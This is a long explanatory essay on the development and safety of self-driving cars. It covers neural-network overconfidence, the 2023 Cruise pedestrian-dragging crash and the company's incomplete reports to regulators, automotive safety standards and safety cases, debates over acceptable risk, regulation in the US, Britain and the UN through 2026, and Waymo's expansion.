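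Some evidence suggests that rare events deserve less weight. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that testers should check basic driving skills as well as extreme cases. That seems right, but the figure is weaker evidence about severe crashes than it appears, because most reported crashes are minor, and in many of them a human driver ran into the automated car. A crash on a dry, well-marked road can also involve a combination of movements that was new to the software.

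### How a network can be sure and wrong

A car could cope with many rare situations by slowing down whenever it detected something unfamiliar. Recognition networks are poor at detecting unfamiliar things, partly because of how they calculate their scores.

A typical network first gives each possible label a raw score. It then raises e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their sum, so that the final scores add up to 100%. If the labels are "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle", with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the final scores are 67%, 24% and 9%. They would still add up to 100% if the object were a mattress. A high final score means that one label's raw score was much higher than the others, which can happen even when none of the labels fits.

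Some designers add a label for unknown objects. But the network learns that label from the strange objects the designers thought to collect, and the next one on the road may look nothing like those.

Training makes the scores more extreme. The usual penalty during training is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the network's score for the correct label. The penalty is 0.105 at 90%, 0.010 at 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%. Since it never reaches zero, training can keep reducing it by enlarging the raw scores, even after the network labels every training example correctly. Multiplying the raw scores above by five gives 10, 5 and 0, which raises the score for "pedestrian" from 67% to 99.3%, although the labels stay in the same order and the network has no new information about the object.

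Guo, Pleiss and colleagues measured the result in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They compared a small network of a 1998 design with a much deeper one from 2016 on the same set of photographs. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer one was right more often but was overconfident, and its confidence typically differed from its accuracy by about 17 percentage points. A simple repair, dividing all the raw scores by one number chosen using examples kept out of training, cut the gap on that test to about 1 point. For example, dividing 10, 5 and 0 by five brings the 99.3% back to 67%.

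The repair relies on new inputs resembling the ones used to choose the number. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2019) that, for a very common type of network, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves further from the training data in almost any direction. Far enough out, the raw scores grow in proportion to the distance, which has the same effect as multiplying them by five, then by fifty. If the scores are divided by a fixed number, confidence still approaches 100%, but further from the training data. The proof concerns extreme inputs, and camera images are limited because each pixel has a maximum brightness. The theorem therefore shows that nothing in the network's design prevents high confidence about a mattress, but not that the confidence will be high.

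Researchers have since built separate detectors for unfamiliar objects, and these have improved a lot. SegmentMeIfYouCan (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) tests detectors on street photographs containing things such as stray animals, whose pixels they have to mark. A simple method that treats low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar object, when set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pixels, also flagged about 72% of the ordinary ones. RbA, a method that Nayal and colleagues published in 2023, flagged only about 5% of the ordinary pixels after extra training on street scenes with foreign objects pasted in.

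A moving car would need far fewer false alarms than that. Suppose one camera image in 100,000 shows something unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those images while wrongly flagging only 1% of the rest. The detector would raise about 1,050 false alarms for each correct one, or one false alarm every ten seconds at ten images a second. A car that braked for all of them would be undrivable and would probably cause rear-end collisions. Uber's engineers had delayed hard braking in the car that crashed in Tempe because they worried about false alarms.

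### Sales and closures

GM, Tesla and Ford missed the dates they had promised while engineers worked through such problems. Each extra year of development cost large companies hundreds of millions of dollars, and several gave up.

Uber was the first to give up its self-driving unit. In 2019 Toyota, the parts maker DENSO and SoftBank's Vision Fund invested $1 billion in the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber’s Advanced Technologies Group* (2020). On 7 December 2020 Uber agreed to sell it to Aurora in a deal that valued it at about $4 billion, as Silicon Republic reported in *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020). Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora and got 26% of the company, according to Chapman and Hull's *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (2020).

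Lyft sold its self-driving unit to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million in April 2021. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, a start-up Ford had committed $1 billion to five years earlier, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. Ford shifted its work to driver assistance, which it could sell straight away.

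The closures are weaker evidence about the technology than they may seem. Rising interest rates had made investors less patient in 2022, and a company can abandon technology that works if it will take too long to become profitable. Waymo and Cruise were already carrying passengers without a driver when Argo closed. Brooks credits Cruise with the first regular service in the downtown area of a major American city.

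### The Cruise crash

Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission let it expand its paid service, despite dozens of complaints from the fire service and others about cars blocking roads and emergency scenes. A week later a Cruise car with a green light failed to give way to a fire truck that had its siren on, and the two collided. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told Cruise to halve its fleet.

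The crash that ended the service happened at 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023. In January 2024 Cruise (2024) released a legal review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted engineering review by the consultancy Exponent. Stanford CIS (2024), a law school's internet research centre, points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants, but Exponent had access to the car's data. The timings below come from its review, and some speeds come from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), for which Koopman read them from the review's graphs. The Cruise car was empty and waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver.

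| Seconds from impact | Cruise car's speed, mph | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Lights are green for the cars, and a woman steps into the far crosswalk against the signal |
| −7.7 | About 6 | Software predicts that she will clear its lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | 15 | Oncoming traffic blocks her, and she stops in the Nissan's lane |
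| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.3 | About 19 | Software correctly labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Software orders the car to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The car hits her, and software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | Slowing | The left front wheel runs over her |
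| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | Rising to 7.7 | The car starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 3.8 | Under 8 | Her body holds the car back, and the left front wheel spins |
| 5.8 | Slowing | Software detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops about 20 feet further on, with a rear wheel on her legs |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites reports that she will receive a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

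Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. People take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, and she landed in front of the car only 0.78 seconds before the impact. If the software had commanded braking the moment she landed, the car would have stopped just in time to avoid touching her, but the software took about half a second to issue the command.

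Koopman thinks the important mistake came earlier. California's vehicle code requires drivers to slow down or take other care when they approach someone in a crosswalk. The Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone in time. If it had held its speed at 13.5 mph after she left its lane, a rough calculation puts it about 43 feet from her when she landed, twice as far as it was. It would also have needed about half the distance to brake, so it could have stopped in time even with the half-second delay.

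The software was also tracking both the Nissan and the woman, and the paths it predicted for them crossed. It checked whether either would get in the Cruise car's way but could not account for the possibility that they might hit each other. Cruise's staff later called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Although the exact sequence was rare, cars hit pedestrians every day, and a driver who sees it happen in the next lane has good reason to brake, wherever the person ends up. A developer can handle many such rare events at once by programming the car to slow down near any collision, instead of treating each event as a separate problem.

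### Why the fallback made it worse

After a collision, the software chose a fallback based on its classification of what the car had hit and which part of the car was struck. If the car had a serious frontal impact with a person, it was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay put. After a side impact, it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane to get out of the way.

The software worked out where the impact was from the object's tracked position just before contact. The woman was lying close to the front bumper, where the car's body hid most of her from the lidar. Only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to move, but a second error, a wrong label for the lane's edge on its map, made it set off to find a better place to stop.

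Exponent found no broken sensor and no software fault in the ordinary sense. The software had stopped labelling her a pedestrian, but this didn't matter because Cruise's cars treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person after a collision. That was a sensible precaution in case the software confidently misidentified an object, but it didn't protect against errors about the object's location.

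The industry calls the state that a fallback should reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that, despite the name, the SAE definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. Which fallback is safe depends on the situation. Pulling over is sensible after a scraped door but dangerous when someone is under the car. The Cruise car had to work out its situation from the same sensors and tracking that had just failed.

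That dependence also makes the fallback less safe than a simple calculation would suggest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one collision in 1,000 leaves a person under the car, and that the software misjudges one collision in 1,000. If the two were independent, the car would drive off with someone underneath after one collision in a million. But the lidar can't detect objects close to the bumper, so the software is most likely to misjudge the collisions that leave someone under the car. If it misjudges half of those, the car will drive off with someone underneath after one collision in 2,000, which is 500 times as often.

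Other clues were available. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software never classified them, perhaps because its training data had no pictures of legs sticking out from under a car. The front wheel had bumped over her, and two or three seconds earlier the software had been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

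A much simpler rule would have avoided the dragging: after hitting anything that might be a person, the car must stay still until a human has looked. The car requested remote assistance, but it began to move a twentieth of a second after stopping. It was already pulling over by the time staff in Arizona connected, and one of them later said, "You could see and hear the bumps."

The obvious drawback of waiting is a blocked lane. Cruise had been criticized for months for blocking lanes, and Koopman suspects that it programmed the quick pull-over partly in response, though the published reviews don't confirm this. The choice would be understandable, since stranded cars embarrassed the company every week and nobody had yet seen a self-driving car drag someone. Cruise later recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update that it said would have kept the car in this crash where it had stopped.

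### What Cruise told the regulators

Early news reports blamed Cruise's car for the whole crash, so the company's managers focused that night on telling people about the Nissan. At 3:45 am an engineer told colleagues in a message that the car had moved forward with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the day's meetings with officials began, but Cruise kept showing journalists a video that ended before the dragging.

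In the meetings on 3 October, Cruise's staff planned to play officials the full 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". They did not mention the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably froze or blanked the picture, and nobody from Cruise told the officials what they had missed. The video played properly only for the city's police, fire and transport officials, who had no power over Cruise's permits. They noticed at once that the car had moved again and asked to see the video several more times. Cruise's written report to NHTSA that day also left out the dragging, as did another about a week later.

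The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because, it said, the cars could not respond safely to an accident involving a pedestrian and Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. Cruise then stopped all driverless operation. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, other senior staff left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

It is still debatable whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive. Cruise accepted those findings. Ten months later, however, it accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern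 District of California. Cruise paid a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because Quinn Emanuel's statement was largely about the briefings, where Cruise did try to play the whole video, while the criminal charge concerned the written report. Cruise also sent NHTSA the full video on the same day as the false report, which a company attempting a cover-up would be unlikely to do. Both accounts have weaknesses. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and didn't interview any regulators, and companies sometimes admit to a charge because a trial would cost more. The admission is still better evidence, because Cruise had strong reasons to resist the word "intent".

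The fines were small and mattered far less than the loss of Cruise's permits. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for the incomplete reports (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*), and the Public Utilities Commission added $112,500. Koopman argues that the DMV acted more because it felt duped than because of the crash itself. The timing supports this, because Cruise kept its permits for three weeks after the crash and lost them eight days after a meeting at which officials complained that they had not seen the full video before.

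The crash was Cruise's first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles, but one event is too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one injury per million miles to one per 200 million.

On 10 December 2024 GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. Its statement cited the time and money needed to expand the service and an increasingly competitive market, but did not mention the crash. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Published figures for GM's spending on Cruise differ widely. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* puts GM's investment at $2.4 billion and Cruise's operating losses since 2016 at more than $10 billion, against revenue of less than $500 million. The Reuters report in Carsifu's *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) says GM invested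 more than $10 billion, perhaps because that figure includes the money that covered Cruise's losses.

With losses on that scale, GM might eventually have left the market even without the crash. But the crash halted Cruise's driverless service for more than a year while Waymo was expanding, which made the market look much more competitive. GM moved the remaining engineers to driver assistance, including Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep watching the road.

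## Safety standards and the question of how safe is safe enough, 2018 to 2026

No part of the Cruise car had broken when it dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. For most of the 2010s, the car industry's main safety standard dealt only with faults, so engineers had no agreed way to look in advance for dangers that arise without one. They have since written standards that cover such dangers, but none specifies how safe a car has to be, and governments have been answering that question in different ways.

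### What the standards require

ISO 26262 (2011, revised 2018) covers harm caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. Engineers list the ways each function could fail, such as a brake command that never arrives, and rate each failure on three scales. Severity runs from 0 to 3, where 3 means injuries likely to kill. Exposure runs from 0 to 4, where 4 means the car spends more than about a tenth of its driving time in the situation. Controllability runs from 0 to 3, where 3 means fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm.

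If none of the ratings is zero, engineers can add them up. A total of 10 puts the failure in class D, the strictest, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 put it in classes C, B and A. A lower total needs only ordinary quality control. For class D, random hardware faults should cause the failure less than once in 100 million hours, and the standard recommends its most demanding methods for writing and testing the software.

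The ratings change when nobody is at the wheel. A fault that makes a car drift slowly out of its lane on a highway could kill someone (3). Highway driving is common (4), and almost any attentive driver could correct the drift (1), so the ratings add up to 8, or class B. Without a driver, the controllability rating rises to 3, which brings the total to 10, or class D.

ISO 21448 (provisional in 2019, final in 2022) covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken, because the design has a weakness or because people misuse the car in a way the maker could have foreseen. Uber's car in Tempe is an example of a design weakness, since its engineers had deliberately programmed the one-second hold on braking. Engineers applying the standard sort driving situations into four groups and search for conditions, such as low sun or a leg sticking out from under the bumper, that expose such weaknesses.

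| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm with routine tests | Change the design or narrow the operating limits, then test again |
| Unknown | No action needed | Search with long drives, varied simulations and records from the fleet |

Engineers can estimate how often a car will meet a new unsafe situation, even though nobody can list the unknown ones. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good showed that the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of events so far. If a fleet has recorded 10,000 hazardous events, and 400 of them were the only one of their kind, about 4% of future hazardous events will be of a new kind. The estimate assumes that the roads stay the same, and it doesn't measure how severe the new events will be.

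UL 4600 (2020), whose main author was Koopman, requires a company to write a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that its car is acceptably safe for a stated use. An independent assessor checks the argument. The company must address each item in the standard's long lists of hazards and common mistakes, or explain why it doesn't apply. It must also choose measurements that would reveal, after launch, that part of the argument is wrong. The standard doesn't prescribe particular sensors or a number of test miles.

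Liu and colleagues complain that all these standards focus on the vehicle and neglect its effect on surrounding traffic. For example, a car might correctly detect another driver cutting in, brake hard and cause a collision behind it. This criticism is fair to ISO 26262 but less fair to UL 4600, because a safety case can include a claim about the traffic behind, though the company may not test that claim well.

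### Fixed requirements and learned software

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 write down what the software must do, break that into smaller requirements and test each one. Aviation's software guidance, DO-178C (2011), is stricter. Developers of the most critical aircraft software must trace every piece of code to a requirement and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program brakes when an object is ahead and the car is moving, they can show this with three tests, one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

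This method works badly for a network that detects pedestrians. Nobody can fully describe what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers train the network on examples. The code is mostly multiplication and addition, so processing a single photograph can run nearly every line. A tester could therefore report full coverage without learning how the network handles a child in a dinosaur costume. The network's behavior depends on millions of learned numbers, and no reviewer can trace any one of them to a requirement.

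In practice, the training data replace the requirements. If the data contain no pictures of legs sticking out from under a car, no document will show the omission. Aircraft makers have mostly avoided this problem by keeping learned software out of critical functions, but carmakers have not found a hand-written program that recognises pedestrians well enough.

Newer guidance calls for developers to specify and inspect the data as well as the code. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers cars, and the European aviation regulator published similar guidance in 2021 and 2024. An inspector can then ask how many images show children at night and who checked the labels. This moves the review closer to the source of mistakes, but the result is still a statistic, such as the share of test images the network gets right, rather than the line-by-line assurance that aircraft software has.

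### A safety case for one hazard

A safety case is easiest to understand through a single hazard, such as a child running out from between parked cars. A car's stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay between the child coming into view and the brakes acting, and *a* is its deceleration. A hypothetical car travelling at 20 miles an hour (8.9 metres per second), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, would cover 2.7 metres before braking and 5.0 metres while braking.

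| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On residential streets, the car will not hit a child who comes into view at least 8 metres ahead |
| Argument | The car keeps to 20 mph beside parked cars, brakes within 0.3 seconds and stops in 7.7 metres |
| Evidence | Speed records from the fleet, brake tests, 300 track runs with a child-sized dummy and no contact, simulations with varied clothing and light |
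| Assumptions | Dry road, clean sensors, no change to the software since the tests |
| Finding that would defeat it | Fleet records show a delay of 0.5 seconds when only the child's head is visible |

With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the car needs 9.5 metres to stop, so it would hit a child 8 metres away at about 11 miles an hour. The extra fifth of a second defeats the claim, even though the car passed every track test and has never hit a child. The company could restore the claim by lowering the car's speed to 17 miles an hour.

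The assumptions need checking too. On a wet road, where the car might brake at only 5 metres per second squared, stopping from 20 miles an hour takes 10.7 metres even with the shorter delay. The company must either slow the car in rain or keep it off these streets. The track evidence is also weaker than it looks. By the formula for a clean record, 300 runs without contact show with 95% confidence only that the chance of contact is below 1%, and only for children who resemble the dummy.

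The claim doesn't cover a child who appears 4 metres ahead. The car would hit that child at about 17 miles an hour, or at about 8 if it had been travelling at 15. A full safety case needs another claim for this situation. The impact speeds can be calculated, but someone has to decide what risk is acceptable, and therefore how slowly the car should pass every row of parked vehicles.

A known weakness of safety cases is that their writers may collect only evidence that supports the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. UL 4600 is meant to prevent this by requiring an independent assessor and measurements that could prove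 the argument wrong, but the company may choose and pay the assessor.

### Positions on the required level

In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) argued for releasing self-driving cars early. They modelled 500 possible futures to compare allowing the cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting never saved more lives in the long run.

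RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two possible futures. In one, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than human drivers, become about 90% safer by 2035, and cover 80% of American miles after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, the cars go on sale in 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers adopt them faster, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

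A rough calculation gives almost the same ratio. If the cars' share of miles rises in a straight line and yearly deaths would otherwise stay constant, early release prevents about 21 years' worth of road deaths by 2070, and waiting prevents about 11. Only 1.4 of the 21 come before 2035, while the cars are still improving. The rest come later because good cars are already widespread by then. The case for early release depends heavily on the cars improving afterwards. If the cars released in 2020 had stayed just 10% safer, they would have prevented only 2.4 years' worth of deaths, and waiting would have been much better.

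It also depends on someone being able to tell that a car is 10% safer. By the method that gave 11 billion miles for a 20% improvement, proving a 10% improvement would take roughly 50 billion. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted way to measure this. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cost the most lives of all, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better and nearly perfect. Cruise's collapse after a single crash makes that warning look sensible. (Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving company. RAND disclosed this and said that neither Kalra's spouse nor Nuro had influenced the report.)

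Others want a large margin. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, accepts human drivers as a starting point but says that fleets must be "magnitudes safer" if they are to expand, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). One good reason is that drunk drivers raise the average death rate. If drunk driving causes 30% of deaths but accounts for very few miles, sober drivers' death rate is about 70% of the average, so a car 10% safer than average would be nearly 30% more dangerous than a sober driver. A large margin is also much easier to prove. The counterargument is that people die during the wait, including some who would have taken a driverless taxi home instead of driving drunk.

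Average risk can also fall while one group's risk rises. Suppose crashes in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians each year, and new cars cut occupant deaths to 40 but raise pedestrian deaths to 30. Total deaths fall by 30%, yet pedestrians, who gain nothing from the cars, are worse off. Some people would therefore forbid any increase in risk to any group. This rule is hard to apply strictly, because small groups have few crashes and some will appear worse off by chance. It could also block a car that slightly raises one group's risk but saves many lives overall.

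Koopman and William Widen, a law professor, proposed a different test in *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023). The manufacturer should be liable if its car does something that would be negligent in a human driver, however good the fleet's overall record is. Courts already hold a driver who runs a red light and kills someone liable, even after 20 years without a crash. Under this test, Cruise would have to defend one of its cars speeding up towards a woman in a crosswalk, whatever its crash rate.

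The main objection is that the test applies to one event at a time. A fleet could prevent hundreds of deaths and still make a few mistakes that no careful person would make. Koopman and Widen's proposal would make the company pay for those mistakes without necessarily taking the cars off the road, which seems reasonable. But a regulator can't use the proposal to decide whether to allow a fleet in the first place, so it can only supplement a required crash rate.

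### What the public accepts

People usually say they want self-driving cars to be more than slightly safer than human drivers. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed about 500 people in China and estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) attributed part of this demand to the fact that most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is only slightly better than average seems worse to them than their own driving.

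Participants in six public workshops held by British officials gave moderate support to the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Their support grew once they understood that this standard was higher than that of the average driver. They described good driving in terms of how a driver behaves and seldom mentioned crash rates. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the standard and 39% opposed it, some because they thought it was too low and others because they doubted that the cars could meet it.

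Liu and colleagues at Michigan cite a survey in which only 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving car, yet Waymo says it provides more than half a million rides a week. Supporters of early release can argue that people accept the cars more readily in practice than in surveys. But those passengers chose to ride, so their use of the service is little evidence of what pedestrians would accept.

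### What the law required in late 2026

| | Check before launch | Required standard of driving | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | No specific standard, but no unreasonable safety risk | Driving tests in development |
| California | Permits from two state agencies | Traffic law, and no unreasonable risk to the public | In force |
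| Great Britain | Government authorisation | Careful and competent human driver | Pilot permits since May 2026, full scheme due in late 2027 |
| UN regulation | National authority reviews the safety case and audits the company | Competent and careful human driver | Adopted in June 2026, due in force in early 2027 |

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, and no official approves a model before it goes on sale. In the speech *CES* (2026), NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, acknowledged that none of those standards tests how well an automated system drives. Inside Global Tech (2026) reports, for example, that NHTSA proposed in June 2026 to let driverless cars do without a brake pedal as long as they still stop within the required distance. The agency noted that whether a car brakes at the right moment was "an independent question".

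NHTSA mostly acts after something goes wrong. Its 2021 order, which it eased in 2025, requires companies to report crashes, and the agency can require a recall when a system poses an unreasonable risk. In May 2026, for instance, based on crash reports and video, it began investigating how cars from Avride, a company operating in Texas, changed lanes and responded to vehicles and objects ahead. This approach can correct a whole fleet quickly, but only after other road users have been exposed to the fault.

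NHTSA is now working on driving tests. In *SAE ATS Keynote* (2026), Morrison announced a joint programme with SAE to produce competency standards within a year. The rule is at an early stage, and the Office of Management and Budget listed the first request for public comment for October 2026. Morrison wants to finish it before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026) reported that by early December NHTSA had begun pilot tests at junctions with several companies, which it did not name.

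Two taxis without steering wheels show how much the present system leaves to the manufacturer. Zoox asked for an exemption from the standards its vehicle didn't meet and waited about ten months. In July 2026 NHTSA allowed it to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles over two years (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). Tesla certified its Cybercab itself and started carrying passengers without an exemption. In September NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla could do that, and IT之家 noted that there was no further news of it by early December.

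Congress has been slower. The SELF DRIVE Act would set federal safety standards for automated cars and override state laws. A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 in February 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). An earlier draft bill would have required a safety case, but Smart Cities Dive reported that manufacturers could have certified it themselves.

States can set stricter rules, as California has. A company there needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), first to test with a driver, then to test without one and finally to deploy. It needs another permit from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. In April 2025 the DMV proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars. That would screen out bad systems, but 50,000 miles without a crash would show only, with 95% confidence, that a car crashes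 no more than 18 times as often as a human driver. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, since there is no driver to ticket.

California's main power is to withdraw permission, as it did with Cruise in 2023 and with Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026. In Waymo's case, the DMV applied something close to Koopman's test by acting on how the cars behaved around roadworks and police cars, even though the company's figures showed far fewer injuries than human drivers cause.

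Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government will authorise a car before launch, and only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act aims for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer with them than without them. In June 2026 the Department for Transport published ten draft principles for applying the Act, and the consultation closed in September. The draft sets the standard at that of a careful and competent human driver and no higher. The department argued that a stricter standard would delay the benefits of self-driving cars and that nobody had defined one that officials could measure.

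The department also rejected a numerical target, because British fleets will be too small for years to produce meaningful statistics and crash figures will be available only after the decision to authorise. Its assessors will instead judge how the cars behave, using a framework that driving examiners helped to develop. The Dutch regulator is considering a similar approach and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Assessing behaviour is practical, but it relies on the department's assumption that cars which behave well in an assessment will also crash less. That assumption is most likely to fail in rare situations, so the yearly safety report that the Act requires will be very important.

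The department writes in its consultation that better road safety should not come at the expense of any group of road users, but its draft principle is weaker and rules out only a "disproportionate increase" in a group's risk. The principle might therefore not protect pedestrians in the imaginary city above.

The full British scheme should start in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can run pilots under permits that last up to five years. These permits have been available since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*. Officials judge the cars in these pilots under a 2018 law, as the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger service permits* explains.

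The UN's vehicle forum adopted its rules in June 2026 as Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and as a parallel global text, for countries that write their own standards, including the United States. Both require a safety case, an audited safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after launch. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official explained that the drafts rely more on these measures than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

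The American delegation voted in favour, but the text has no legal force in the United States. Morrison said a month later that it was not specific enough for American law, which requires objective tests. He wants a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether its car complies. Fixed tests can offer that certainty, and they stop a company from arguing that it should pass despite a poor result. But engineers can tune a car to pass tests they know about, and nobody can write a test for a situation they haven't foreseen. A safety case can cover more, though the result depends on how thoroughly the assessor examines it.

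## The measured record of driverless fleets, 2020 to 2026

Waymo was running driverless taxis while regulators were still working out how to assess them. Its cars drove 74,000 miles with no human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, according to company figures that Teoh and colleagues cite. By the end of June 2026, they had driven a total of 271.3 million miles across five metropolitan areas. That is enough to compare the cars' injury crashes with those of human drivers, but not yet enough to compare deaths.

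### What made the service possible

Waymo achieved this partly by limiting where its cars drove. For years its driverless cars stayed off freeways, kept to cities with little snow and drove only on streets the company had mapped in detail. The maps record kerbs, lanes, crossings and traffic lights. The car locates itself to within a few centimetres by matching its lidar readings to the map, which also shows where to look for a traffic light before it comes into view. Waymo's cars also use cameras, lidar and radar together, whereas Tesla's taxis use only cameras, which makes them cheaper to build.

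Simulation let engineers replay difficult situations and vary them. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, and replaced each driver with its software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less impressive than the second, because a car that never speeds or runs a red light, and has no driver who could be drunk, will start few fatal crashes.

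When the software can't interpret a scene, the car slows or stops and requests remote assistance. California's Public Utilities Commission collects one measure of how often this happens. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 206 miles. In 2023, Cruise's cars received help every four or five miles. The two figures may not count the same thing, since a car can also receive advice without stopping, so the real difference is probably smaller.

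Waymo also opens each city in stages, usually to its own employees first and then to a growing share of the public. In September 2026 it began admitting riders from the tens of thousands who had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). If the software handles some local condition badly, only a few cars will encounter it at first.

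### The fleets in late 2026

Those openings brought Waymo's service to 14 cities. In October it added nearly 250 square miles in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It had about 4,000 cars that month and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its interim target was 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. In California alone, Waymo's cars gave 1.53 million rides in September, or about 51,000 a day.

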